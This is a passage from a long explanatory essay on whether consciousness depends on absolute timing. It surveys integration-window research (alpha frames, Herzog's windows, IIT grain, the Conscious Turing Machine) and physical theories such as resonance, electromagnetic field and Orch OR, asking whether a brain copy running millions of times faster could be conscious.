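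The changes are also far smaller than those that matter for electronics. Theta differs severalfold between mice and humans, and the lizards' sleep cycle stretched by a factor of 3.3. A BrainScaleS-2 chip runs 1,000 times faster than biology, and the imagined copy of a brain runs 25 million times faster. Animal brains can't change speed that much, because cooling silences neurons long before it slows them a thousandfold, and heating a brain by even ten degrees would kill it. Every observation in this section is therefore consistent both with the view that consciousness fails above 1,000 Hz and with the view that it would survive at a gigahertz.

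## How long a conscious moment must last

Natural variation in gamma frequency does not test the window view. To assess that view, we need to know how long brains take to form a conscious moment and what determines that time.

A theory can define the integration window as a fixed number of milliseconds, a number of cycles of some rhythm, or the time some process in the system takes to finish. The imagined copy of a brain that runs 25 million times faster fails a requirement of 100 milliseconds, but it can meet a requirement of one cycle or one completed process, because its cycles and processes are shorter by the same factor.

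Latency is the delay between an event and the moment a person becomes aware of it, which is different from the length of a window. A television broadcast can reach viewers five seconds late and still show 25 frames a second. Awareness could likewise lag well behind the world while changing many times a second.

### Varela's three timescales

In 1999 the neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed that experienced time rests on neural processes at three timescales. He labelled them 1/10, 1 and 10, after their rough length in seconds:

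- **1/10:** elementary events, which last about 10 to 100 milliseconds. The rhythms of single cells and the time over which synapses add up their inputs set this scale. Two stimuli closer together than this tend to merge.
- **1:** a complete mental act, such as recognizing a face. Varela identified this scale with the present moment as people live it.
- **10:** the linking of such acts into longer stretches, such as a sentence or a story.

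The middle scale comes from the behaviour of coupled oscillators. For someone to recognize a face, groups of neurons in distant brain areas have to adjust to each other until they lock in phase, which takes time. The resulting assembly then has to dissolve before a different one can form. A moment lasts as long as this process takes, so its length depends on the assemblies involved. Varela did not assume an internal clock or a fixed integration period.

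*Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind* describes an experiment with Mooney figures, which are black-and-white shapes that most people see as a face when upright but as meaningless patches when upside down. When people saw a face, gamma synchrony between distant electrodes rose 200 to 260 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It then fell far below its starting level, reached its lowest point at around 500 milliseconds, and rose again at around 700. The strength of the gamma oscillations was similar whether or not people saw a face. Varela and Thompson suggest that the brain actively breaks up one neural assembly to make way for the next, and that this divides experience into moments.

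The two peaks are about 470 milliseconds apart, or about 17 cycles of a 37 Hz rhythm. But this gap is a poor estimate of how long a conscious moment lasts, because the second peak coincided with the button press and also occurred when people saw no face. If they had responded faster, the peaks would probably have been closer together.

Recordings from cats suggest that assemblies can also last much longer. The animals watched a grating and had to press a key when its orientation changed, 2 to 4 seconds later. Activity in visual, parietal and motor areas became correlated as soon as a cat attended to the grating, and the correlation grew until the task ended. Either one assembly lasted seconds, or many assemblies formed and dissolved too quickly for the correlations to reveal them. Varela and Thompson concede that the human evidence is only correlational.

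If Varela's derivation is right, a moment has no fixed length in milliseconds. In the copy that runs 25 million times faster, an assembly that takes half a second to form and dissolve would do so in 20 nanoseconds, and the derivation would still apply. Varela and Thompson also insist that the brain works as part of a body in an environment, so they might object to the copy for that reason. *Neurofenomenología del tiempo según Francisco Varela* (2013) raises the further problem that the three scales are measured by the clock and may not explain time as people experience it.

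### Alpha cycles as frames

Since at least the 1960s, some researchers have suspected that perception works like a film, as a series of still frames, with one frame per cycle of the alpha rhythm. Events would merge only if they fell in the same cycle. A cycle at 10 Hz lasts 100 milliseconds, and many simple stimuli merge or interact within intervals of about that length or less.

The proposal predicts that people with faster alpha should be able to separate events that others see as one. Samaha and Postle (2015) tested this in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*. Volunteers saw two 40-millisecond flashes, 10 to 50 milliseconds apart, on half the trials and a single flash on the rest. The single flash lasted as long as a whole pair, so volunteers could not use duration to guess the answer. Among the 20 people analyzed, those with faster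 alpha needed shorter gaps to tell two flashes from one. The correlation was −0.50 for alpha recorded with eyes closed and −0.61 for alpha recorded just before the flashes. Theta and beta frequencies did not predict performance.

Frames would explain this result. Suppose two flashes begin 70 milliseconds apart, and the timing of the frames doesn't depend on the flashes. If each frame lasts 110 milliseconds, the flashes begin in different frames 64% of the time (70 divided by 110). If each frame lasts 85 milliseconds, they do so 82% of the time.

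However, people might also report a single flash because they missed the other one. The visual system responds well in some phases of the alpha cycle and poorly in others, and two flashes half a cycle apart would fall in opposite phases. Samaha and Postle acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish fused flashes from a missed flash, because the two flashes were identical. Later researchers used patterns that alternate for a full second, which makes a miss an unlikely explanation, and still found narrower windows in people with faster alpha.

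Samaha and Postle also found that the same person's alpha was only a few hundredths of a hertz faster before correct answers than before wrong ones. At 10.5 Hz, a rise of 0.04 Hz shortens the cycle from 95.2 to 94.9 milliseconds, which would rarely change whether two flashes fall into the same frame. They suggest that EEG understates the true change because it combines signals from neurons whose frequency changes and neurons whose frequency doesn't.

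The proposal also covers combinations of sight and sound. If a single flash comes with two beeps in quick succession, people often see two flashes. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, varied the interval between the beeps from 36 to 204 milliseconds. The illusion occurred up to an interval of about 100 milliseconds on average, and this limit was longer in people with longer alpha cycles (a correlation of 0.70 in 22 people). Applying a weak alternating current to the scalp lengthened the limit when the current's frequency was below a person's own alpha frequency and shortened it when the frequency was above.

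### Replications and failures

Samaha and Romei, in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, combined 27 experiments that compared people's alpha frequency with their temporal resolution. The average correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.53), which means that differences in alpha frequency account for about a fifth of the differences in temporal resolution between people. All 27 correlations were in the predicted direction, ranging from 0.09 to 0.85. Both researchers had helped to establish the effect, but they also tried analysis choices that work against it. For example, they counted all 75 correlations in the literature separately, which gave more weight to null results, and still found a correlation of 0.31.

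More than a third of those 75 correlations came from one experiment in which the effect did not appear. Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, tested 20 people over several days with one or two flashes and up to two beeps. They found that alpha frequency did not affect how well people could distinguish one flash from two, or their bias towards either answer, whether they compared different people or different moments within the same person.

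Samaha and Romei reply that the experiment was probably too small, since detecting a correlation of the size they estimate requires between 33 and 65 people. But Samaha and Postle's original experiment also had only 20 people, and small experiments that find large effects are more likely to be published. The reply is also weaker against the within-person comparison, which relies on many trials per person.

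Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024) reviewed the same field in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception* and reached a less favourable verdict. They call the evidence contentious, partly because teams analyse their recordings in very different ways, and ask for experiments that change alpha frequency and show a consistent effect on the window. *Auditory stimuli extend the temporal window of visual integration* provides some evidence of this kind. Stimulation at 13 Hz narrowed the window for two flashes and stimulation at 8 Hz widened it, but only when no beep accompanied the flashes.

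Later results are mixed. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) extends the proposal to the signals that make people feel a body is their own. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) accepts the findings on flashes but finds no link between alpha frequency and illusions about the position of moving objects. The correlation for flashes is therefore probably real, but it may not hold for perception in general.

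The correlation may have nothing to do with frames. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, examined masking in 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower alpha. Some of the intervals between target and mask were longer than an alpha cycle, so the two should have fallen into different frames whatever a person's alpha frequency. The researchers found that alpha frequency was related to more than the ability to separate stimuli in time. Faster alpha may simply accompany better visual processing.

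The timing of the cycles should matter as well as their length. Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange (2024) found in *Prestimulus Alpha Phase Modulates Visual Temporal Integration* that people's success at combining two images depended on the phase of earlier brain rhythms. But the effect covered 6 to 20 Hz, a much wider range than the alpha band, and came 500 to 800 milliseconds before the images. If a frame boundary fell between the images, we would expect the clearest effect much closer to them. *Visual Processing by Hierarchical and Dynamic Multiplexing* (2024) proposes that the brain processes one object per alpha cycle, but notes that direct evidence is mostly lacking.

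If the frames are real, the window would last one alpha cycle rather than a fixed number of milliseconds. A person with alpha at 9 Hz would have a window of 111 milliseconds and a person with alpha at 11.5 Hz a window of 87 milliseconds, with no sign that either is less conscious. People whose liver disease has affected their brain tend to have slower alpha and to see a flickering light as steady at lower frequencies, so their windows may be longer still. A person's alpha also seems to slow down when a task requires combining two stimuli and to speed up when it requires separating them. In the fast copy, alpha would run at 250 MHz and each window would last 4 nanoseconds.

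The frame proposal is harder to apply to a chip that is not a copy of a brain. It sets the brain's frame at one alpha cycle, or about four gamma cycles, but gives no rule for finding the equivalent in a system with a single rhythm. An array of identical 1 GHz oscillators has no slower rhythm that corresponds to alpha, so "one cycle" could only mean one nanosecond.

### Longer windows and later awareness

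The vision scientist Michael Herzog and his colleagues have found windows several times longer than an alpha cycle. In 2019 Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog showed people a line followed by two streams of lines that spread outwards from it. If the first line had a small sideways break, people saw the later lines as broken too, although they were straight. If a later line had a break in the opposite direction, the two breaks cancelled out and people could not report them separately.

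The breaks combined in this way over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. But two breaks close together did not combine if they fell into different windows. This is hard to explain if traces of each break simply fade with time, because breaks closer together should then always combine more.

Herzog explains such results with a two-stage account. In the first stage, the brain analyses a scene unconsciously and almost continuously, and can track differences of a few milliseconds. In the second, the finished result becomes conscious all at once. The account explains how people can judge fast motion and tell brief flashes from long ones even if conscious percepts arrive only a few times a second. The percept would represent a flash as brief without having to be brief itself.

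A window of 450 milliseconds spans four and a half cycles of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm, so Herzog's windows and alpha cycles cannot both be the frames of conscious perception. Alpha might still set the timing of some unconscious processing. Herzog's windows also begin when a stimulus appears, but the cycles of an ongoing rhythm would do so only if the stimulus reset the rhythm. The windows fit better with a process that starts with the stimulus and lasts until the brain settles on an interpretation.

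Global workspace theory specifies a delay before awareness rather than how long a conscious moment lasts. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, quote a 2011 description of the theory by Stanislas Dehaene and others. In that description, activity from a stimulus moves up through the cortex without becoming conscious for roughly the first 100 to 300 milliseconds. If it fits the person's goals and attention, it then "ignites": the network amplifies and sustains it while suppressing rival activity. The rise in beta synchrony that Gaillard and colleagues found 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word fits this schedule. The burst of gamma synchrony that Melloni and colleagues found at around 100 milliseconds came too early to be awareness itself on this account, but it could have been a step towards it.

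The figure of 300 milliseconds reflects how many stages the activity passes through in a human brain and how long each one takes. In the fast copy the same stages would take 12 nanoseconds and the activity would still ignite, so the idea of ignition does not depend on that figure.

A supporter of the window view therefore has several durations to choose from. Samaha and Romei, who defend the link with alpha, accept that no single window covers all features and senses. People can separate two flashes 40 to 60 milliseconds apart, while some motion effects imply windows of hundreds of milliseconds, and others imply windows of seconds. Each duration also varies between people. A supporter could require only a broad range, such as 40 milliseconds to a few seconds, but would then have to explain why 4 nanoseconds is too short when the explanations for the brain's own windows all refer to how fast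 its parts work.

### How integrated information theory chooses a grain

Integrated information theory, whose prediction of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex failed in the Cogitate experiment, deals with duration more explicitly. It starts from the observation that each experience has a definite grain in time. A person watching a film sees movement over tenths of a second, but not the microseconds within them. The theory therefore requires a conscious system to have a definite grain too, and includes a rule for finding it.

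Safron (2020), in *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, summarizes how integrated information theory identifies a conscious system. Integrated information, or phi, measures how much a system's present state constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate phi, a theorist divides the system at its weakest point and measures how much of this constraint is lost. The theorist repeats the calculation for different sets of parts and different grains of space and time. Only the combination with the highest phi counts as a conscious system, and the theory excludes all others that overlap with it.

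Two units that copy each other, a standard toy system in this field, show how the choice of grain works. Each unit is on or off. Every 10 milliseconds, each copies the other's previous state, with a 10% chance of error. The pair's four possible starting states are equally likely. A simple stand-in for phi is the information that the pair's present state carries about its later state, minus the information that each unit carries about its own later state.

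| Interval between the two states | Information from the pair | Information from the units separately | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1.91 bits | 1.80 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.06 bits | 0 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 20 milliseconds | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits | 0 bits |
| 30 milliseconds | 0.40 bits | 0 bits | 0.40 bits |

After 10 milliseconds, each unit's state depends entirely on the other's earlier state. A copy that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, so the pair carries 1.06, while neither unit's old state carries any information about its new one. After 20 milliseconds, each state has returned to the unit where it began, and the units' separate pasts predict their present states as well as the pair's past does. After 30 milliseconds, the states have crossed over again, but three rounds of copying have introduced more errors. Over a single millisecond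 the units usually keep their states, so the figures in the top row are averages over nine steps without copying and one with it.

The difference is largest at 10 milliseconds, so that is the pair's grain. If the units copied each other a million times faster, every 10 nanoseconds, with the same error rate, the table would be the same except that its intervals would be in nanoseconds, and the grain would be 10 nanoseconds. Under the theory, the original pair's grain is 10 milliseconds only because its units update every 10 milliseconds.

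The full calculation uses particular states as well as averages, and it builds a coarse grain by grouping short steps into longer ones, whereas the table only skips steps. In 2016, Erik Hoel and colleagues used small model networks to show that a coarser grain can have more integrated information than a finer one, even with the full measure. If it couldn't, the theory would always pick out the finest physical grain in the brain and couldn't explain why experience seems to unfold over tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

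Integrated information theory sets no fixed duration for a conscious moment, unlike theories that derive one from a physical law. If every process in a network sped up by the same factor, the time grain with the most integrated information would shrink by that factor and phi would not change. The theory therefore agrees with the relational view, at least for an exact sped-up copy.

Real hardware can't speed up in every respect. Signals in a chip may travel a million times faster than signals in a brain, but the chip's atoms don't move a million times faster than the atoms in neurons. Because the theory compares all grains, including very fine ones, some process inside the components could have more integrated information than the network as a whole. The network would then not be conscious at the grain its designers intended, and possibly not at all. To find out, someone would have to compare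 the grains of the actual chip, which is far beyond present methods for any large system.

The kind of hardware also matters. According to Safron's comparison of theories, integrated information theory implies that a conventional computer cannot be conscious, even if it simulates a brain perfectly. Under this theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes within the machine, which do not have the structure of the simulated brain. Running the simulation faster or slower would not change that. An analog network whose oscillators physically influence each other is a better candidate for consciousness.

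### Grains set by a system's own states

Other theorists let a system's dynamics determine the grain of experience but doubt that only one grain can be right. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, identify experience with a system's path through its macrostates, which are large groups of similar states that the system moves between in a regular way. In a brain, a macrostate might be a pattern of coordinated firing that lasts for a while and then abruptly gives way to another. The boundaries between macrostates determine the grain of experience, and experience can have structure on several timescales at once.

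Speeding up every process in a system by the same factor leaves its macrostates and the order of the transitions between them unchanged. Moyal and colleagues hold that an artificial system would have the same experiences as a biological one if their macrostates corresponded, and they don't specify how fast the transitions must happen. They do rule out ordinary digital computers, whose states represent something only because engineers have assigned meanings to them.

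Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that simple oscillator arrays have much experience at any speed. If all the units fire in step for a long time, the whole system has very few distinct states, so its experience would be poor. By this standard, the synchronized arrays of spin Hall oscillators would have little experience because they are too uniform, not because they run at 26 GHz.

Safron's main requirement for consciousness is that a system build a coherent model of itself and its world, and he thinks brains use alpha and theta rhythms to do this. His theory, which combines integrated information with the global workspace, assigns basic awareness to alpha frequencies, and conscious access and control to faster rhythms coordinated by theta. Read literally, this would make consciousness depend on roughly 4 to 13 Hz, but a system that built such a model with other rhythms would seem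 to satisfy the main requirement, provided that the model could keep track of the system's surroundings.

### The tick of the Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum propose a model in which the duration of a conscious moment is explicitly a choice. Their Conscious Turing Machine is a simplified global workspace with more than ten million specialised processors. At each clock tick, every processor enters a small packet of information in a knockout tournament. Chance plays a part, but packets with greater weight are more likely to win. The machine places the winning packet in a short-term memory that holds one packet, then broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness in the machine as the arrival of this broadcast.

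A knockout tournament among ten million entrants takes about 23 rounds, because halving ten million 23 times leaves about one. Each round takes one tick. Blum and Blum assume about ten ticks a second, a rate they take from the alpha rhythm, so the competition lasts about 2.3 seconds. The broadcast takes another tick, for a total of about 2.4 seconds.

They remark that people seem to need about this long to become aware of decisions they have made unconsciously. The match is weak evidence for the model, since a different tick length or tournament design would have removed it. If ten packets met in each contest instead of two, the competition would take only seven rounds, or 0.7 seconds. The model's 2.4 seconds is also eight times the 300 milliseconds that workspace theorists give for ignition in the brain.

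Latency and window are also separate in the model. A new competition starts at every tick, before earlier ones have finished, so a new winner emerges every 100 milliseconds even though each competition takes 2.3 seconds. The machine's awareness therefore lags more than two seconds behind but can change ten times a second.

Blum and Blum believe that any properly organized computing system can be conscious, whether it is made of flesh or silicon, and they define nothing in seconds. A tick can be any length as long as each contest finishes within it, and how long that takes depends on the hardware. They give the machine a lifetime of about ten billion ticks, which is about 32 years at ten ticks a second. With a tick of 1 nanosecond, the machine would become aware of each winning packet after about 24 nanoseconds, and its lifetime would be about 10 seconds.

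## Theories that write frequency or duration into a physical law

Blum and Blum can leave the length of a tick unspecified because they define their machine by what it computes. This is harder for theories that identify consciousness with a physical process, because physical laws contain constants, such as the speed of light, that stay the same when a machine runs faster. If consciousness depends on a law with such a constant, a system's absolute speed might matter.

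### General resonance theory

Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has some experience, however slight. Panpsychists have to explain how the experiences of electrons, molecules and neurons combine into the single experience of a person, which philosophers call the combination problem. They don't have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none.

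The proposed answer is shared resonance, which here means oscillation at the same frequency. In this theory, all physical things oscillate, and nearby things synchronize if they are coupled strongly enough. Their waves then reinforce each other instead of cancelling, so energy and information flow faster and in larger amounts. Hunt and Schooler compare the change to water freezing and propose that it merges many small experiences into a larger one. The small experiences continue within it, so a conscious brain has conscious parts. A pile of sand remains a collection of slight experiences because its grains do not resonate together.

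Frequency enters through what they call the boundary conjecture, which makes the limits of a conscious entity depend on the velocity and frequency of the waves that connect its parts. Closer To Truth's *Hunt and Schooler’s General Resonance Theory*, a summary that Hunt checked in 2025, gives the formula:

x = v/f

Here v is the speed of the waves in metres per second, f is their frequency in hertz, and x is the extent of the conscious entity in metres, which equals the distance a wave travels in one cycle. The idea is that an entity can use only the information that reaches it within a cycle.

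Hunt and Schooler list values for several kinds of wave in mammalian brains. The last column here recalculates the distance from the other figures.

| Wave | Velocity | Frequency | Distance per cycle, as published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, human brain | 10 m/s | 40 Hz | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Theta, human brain | 3 m/s | 5 Hz | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Beta, human brain | 0.23 m/s | 25 Hz | 0.0092 m | 0.0092 m |
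| Weak electric fields | 0.1 m/s | Below 1 Hz | About 0.1 m | More than 0.1 m |
| Ripples, mouse brain | 0.016 m/s | 200 Hz | 0.00008 m | 0.00008 m |
| Resonance in tubulin, a protein | "Possibly > c" | 613 THz | 0.0049 m | 0.00000049 m at the speed of light |

Most of the arithmetic is right, but the terahertz row is wrong. A 613-terahertz wave that covers 4.9 millimetres per cycle would travel at 3 trillion metres per second, about 10,000 times the speed of light. At the speed of light, it would cover 0.49 micrometres per cycle. The digits match, so the error is most likely a misplaced decimal point. The corrected distance is much smaller than the body of a neuron, so a resonance at this frequency could not unite even two neurons.

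Choosing the velocity is a bigger problem, because the formula can't set a boundary for a conscious entity until the theory specifies which speed to use. The beta figure comes from waves that cross the motor cortex, and it limits a conscious entity to less than a centimetre. Yet Gaillard and colleagues found beta synchrony between separate brain areas when people saw a word. The fastest axons carry spikes at 80 to 120 metres per second, which at 25 Hz would give a limit of 3.2 to 4.8 metres. The theory treats electromagnetic fields as the main seat of consciousness, and Closer To Truth puts the speed of electromagnetic waves in grey matter at up to 47 kilometres per second. At that speed, the boundary for a 40 Hz rhythm would be almost 1.2 kilometres away.

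### The boundary in faster systems

In a circuit whose signals travel at half the speed of light, a 1 GHz rhythm has a boundary of 15 centimetres, not much less than the 25 centimetres for gamma in the brain. At the same signal speed, a 40 kHz rhythm on a BrainScaleS-2 chip has a boundary of 3.75 kilometres, and neither figure rules out a conscious machine.

Spin waves, which are ripples in the magnetization of a material, are much slower. If they travel at 1 kilometre per second, the right order of magnitude for thin magnetic films, they cover only 38 nanometres per cycle at 26.2 GHz, the frequency of the large spin Hall array. A square array of 48,750 oscillators, each 10 nanometres wide, is at least 2 micrometres across even without gaps. If spin waves carry the coupling, the formula would therefore divide the array into thousands of separate entities, although all its oscillators run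 in step. Synchrony can extend much further than v/f because each oscillator only has to influence its neighbours for synchrony to spread across the array.

The theory does not favour any particular frequency. A uniform speed-up that leaves distances unchanged multiplies velocity and frequency by the same factor a, so the boundary is av/af, which is still v/f. In the imagined copy that runs 25 million times faster, gamma waves would have to travel at 250 million metres per second, or 83% of the speed of light. If waves on the chip travelled at only half the speed of light, the boundary would shrink from 25 to 15 centimetres, and an engineer could compensate by making the copy 40% smaller in each direction.

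The boundary conjecture requires Lf/v, the delay in cycles across a system of length L, to be no more than one. The equivalent quantity in the delayed Kuramoto model is fτ, but that model does not support a limit of one cycle. With weak coupling, its synchrony can be stable at a delay of two cycles but not at half a cycle.

### Stomachs, choirs and seizures

A brain has many rhythms at once, and each gives a different boundary. Hunt's *Calculating the Boundaries of Consciousness in General Resonance Theory* (2020) proposes that the slowest rhythm the parts share limits the extent of the whole. Young, Hunt and Ericson (2022), in *The Slowest Shared Resonance*, extended this idea to the rest of the body. They predicted that the further an organ is from the brain, the slower the rhythm the two share:

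| Organ | Distance from the brain | Slowest shared rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 5 cm | 3 to 4 Hz |
| Smell centres | 7 to 10 cm | 0.16 to 0.33 Hz |
| Heart | 30 cm | 0.1 Hz |
| Stomach | 50 cm | 0.05 Hz |

The order matches the prediction, but it covers only four organs, and Young and colleagues call the placing of the smell centres tentative. The heart's 0.1 Hz is the frequency of variations in heart rate. If they had used the heartbeat, at roughly 1 Hz, the heart would have had a higher frequency than the smell centres and broken the pattern. They attribute the pattern to lower frequencies travelling faster, yet in the table of brain waves gamma travels faster than theta, which has a lower frequency.

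If slow rhythms set the boundary of a conscious entity, it is also hard to confine that entity to one body. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, point out that choirs and dancers share rhythms. Sound travels 343 metres in a second, so for a choir singing at one beat per second the formula gives a boundary of 343 metres, enough to enclose the singers and most of their audience. A defender of the theory could accept that groups have a consciousness of their own, since the theory already allows conscious entities within conscious entities, but would then have to explain why our experience always seems to be that of one person. Alternatively, people in a choir may not exchange information fast enough for the jump that merges experiences. Hunt has suggested measures of synchrony that might show where this jump occurs, but they still need testing.

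Seizures pose the opposite problem, because large parts of the brain synchronize while the person is unconscious. Hunt and Schooler reply that neurons synchronize locally during a seizure, but the larger-scale synchrony that normal consciousness needs breaks down. This may be true of some seizures, but it doesn't explain Murphy's finding that gamma coupling between the front and back of the cingulate cortex grew stronger under propofol.

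Most scientists would object earlier, to the theory's panpsychist premise. Its defenders answer that they don't credit electrons with anything like human experience, and that a trace of experience in matter is no more mysterious than mass or charge. Closer To Truth doubts that this answer would change many minds. But parts of the theory could survive without the premise. Schooler has also helped develop a model in which nested systems share information through synchrony but need not all be conscious. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* (Sanfey, 2026) argues that without panpsychism such theories have difficulty explaining what subjective experience is for, and that their nesting of entities within entities has no stated limit. Hunt and Schooler concede that even if resonance binds systems together as they propose, not every resonating structure is necessarily conscious.

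### Electromagnetic field theories

General resonance theory is one of several theories that locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field rather than in its neurons. Their main attraction is that a field is continuous, so information from many separate neurons can come together in one physical thing. *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) identified 21 theories that give fields this central role. No direct test has yet confirmed any of the proposed mechanisms.

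*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) describes one of the best-known electromagnetic field theories of consciousness. When neurons fire out of step, their fields mostly cancel. When they fire in step, the fields add up, and the information they carry combines through interference, as overlapping waves do on water. Neurons already close to firing then respond to the combined field through voltage-gated ion channels. In McFadden's view, consciousness is what this process feels like from the inside. He does not specify a frequency at which it must happen.

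The theory does include a field strength threshold of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre. Percy and colleagues trace this figure to the strength needed to influence a neuron in the human brain. For other hardware, they suggest checking whether the field is strong enough to affect at least one working component.

The same reasoning applies to frequency. A neuron's membrane takes time to charge, so it responds weakly to fast signals. For a simple membrane with time constant T, the response to an oscillating input shrinks by the factor

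1/√(1 + (2πfT)²)

If T is 10 milliseconds, the factor is 0.37 at 40 Hz and 0.000000016 at 1 GHz. A field oscillating at 1 GHz would move the membrane voltage about 23 million times less than an equally strong field at 40 Hz. This is a limit of the neuron, because fields add and cancel at 1 GHz just as they do at 40 Hz, and a transistor built for gigahertz signals can respond to them.

McFadden wants engineers to make use of this by building hybrid hardware in which logic circuits both generate a shared field and respond to it. Designers of ordinary chips try hard to stop components from influencing each other through their fields. As a hint that such hardware could work, he cites a 1990s experiment in which University of Sussex researchers evolved a chip's configuration over 5,000 generations until it could tell two tones apart. Some components had no wired connection to the input or output,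 yet the chip worked worse without them, probably because they affected the other components through their fields.

The field does impose one limit, because electromagnetic waves do not travel faster when the machine runs faster. At 40 Hz, a wave in grey matter covers up to 1.2 kilometres per cycle, so the field can rise and fall almost simultaneously across the whole brain. At 1 GHz, a wave on a chip covers 15 centimetres per cycle, so in a brain-sized copy, the field at one end would lag well behind the field at the other. To match the brain's near-simultaneity, the copy would have to be about 20 micrometres wide, leaving each of its 86 billion neurons a cube about 4 nanometres across. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the exact pattern of the field therefore has a reason to doubt that the fast copy would be conscious, even if all its voltages follow the right sequence.

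Susan Pockett's theory comes closer to requiring particular frequencies. As Percy and colleagues summarize it, a field is conscious if it has a certain three-dimensional pattern of charge, with power above a threshold in the range of 1 to 100 Hz. Read literally, this is an absolute-frequency view with a very wide range. Pockett can't justify the range by what neurons respond to, because she holds that conscious fields have no effect on behaviour. The range is either just where researchers find the brain's fields or a basic law that nobody has explained. She has proposed an experiment in which electrodes cancel the local field without disturbing neurons' firing. If awareness disappeared, that would be strong evidence for field theories. Cancelling one frequency range at a time could then show whether any particular range matters.

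Another theory, by Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts, ties simple experiences to local fields that stay stable for roughly 100 to 900 milliseconds, depending on the frequency band. Percy and colleagues suggest that for an artificial system the relevant duration might be anything longer than the time a signal takes to cross the device. For a chip 15 centimetres long, this threshold would be about 1 nanosecond. If they are right, the durations of hundreds of milliseconds are specific to brains and not part of the underlying theory.

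Joachim Keppler's theory gives frequency a more basic role. It relies on the zero-point field, the faint electromagnetic activity that quantum physics predicts even in empty space. Each mode of this field has its own frequency. Keppler proposes that different modes correspond to different elementary qualities of experience, and that a brain has a particular experience by resonating with a particular set of modes. If so, a faster system that resonated with other modes would have different experiences, or perhaps none. But the theory doesn't single out 40 Hz, and one of its proposed mechanisms involves microwaves at around 30 GHz.

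### Whether the brain's fields do anything

Hunt and Jones, in *Fields or firings?*, gather evidence that neurons respond to each other's electric fields. In one set of experiments, Dominique Durand's team cut through slices of mouse hippocampus and found that slow waves still crossed the gap if it was narrower than 400 micrometres. The waves travelled at 0.1 metres per second, too fast to be carried by diffusing chemicals, and continued when drugs blocked the synapses. An opposing electric field stopped them. However, these waves repeat less than once a second, so they provide little evidence about whether the much faster gamma rhythms work through fields.

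Christof Koch remains unconvinced, arguing in an interview that Hunt published in Nautilus as *Are the Brain’s Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?* (2020) that neurons influence each other through spikes and synapses at the timescale relevant to consciousness, which he puts at 5 to 500 milliseconds. He compares brain waves to the sound of a heartbeat, which helps doctors but has no known use to the body. Wolfgang Klimesch, who studies brain oscillations, replies that single oscillations may be weak but can have a strong and selective effect when they synchronize.

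Hunt and Jones also argue that synchronous fields explain the unity of experience better than synchronous firing does, since neurons fire in synchrony during seizures and anaesthesia. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, synchronous firing helps produce synchronous fields. McFadden handles seizures better, arguing that their fields are strong but too repetitive to carry much information. Hunt and Jones accept that a machine that replicated the brain's fields could have a mind, but they don't say whether the same fields running 25 million times faster would count as a replica.

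### Orchestrated objective reduction

The theory of the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff does fix times in seconds. In quantum physics an object can be in a superposition, which roughly means that it is in two states at once, such as two slightly different positions. We never see everyday objects like this, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose's explanation is that gravity makes superpositions unstable. Each of the two arrangements of mass would curve space and time a little differently, and after a while one arrangement wins out. Penrose calls this objective reduction, and estimates how long it takes:

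τ ≈ ħ/E

- τ is how long the superposition lasts, in seconds.
- ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.
- E is a gravitational energy in joules, which measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. It grows with the amount of mass in superposition, and for small displacements also with the distance between its two positions.

Penrose and Hameroff propose that each such collapse involves a flicker of experience. They think that in the brain the collapses take place in microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. The microtubules are supposed to organize, or "orchestrate", the superpositions so that their collapse produces a full conscious moment.

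E has to be about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules for a moment of 25 milliseconds, which is one cycle at 40 Hz. In 1996 Penrose and Hameroff estimated that this would take about 20 billion tubulin molecules in superposition. A moment of 1 nanosecond requires about 1.05 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, or 25 million times as much energy. That would take 25 million times as many molecules if each shifted by the same distance.

Suppose engineers built a copy of the brain with the same superpositions but with signals that ran 25 million times faster. Since neither E nor ħ would change, each conscious moment would still last 25 milliseconds, which is 25 million of the copy's gamma cycles. Speed therefore matters in this theory in a way the relational view can't accommodate. Duration can still vary between conscious systems. One with a larger E would have shorter moments, which Penrose and Hameroff expect to be more intense.

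On this theory, networks of ordinary electronic oscillators wouldn't be conscious even at 40 Hz, because they don't keep large numbers of molecules in an organized superposition.

### From 40 Hz to megahertz

Collisions with water molecules and nearby charges normally destroy a superposition almost at once, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times too short for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds.

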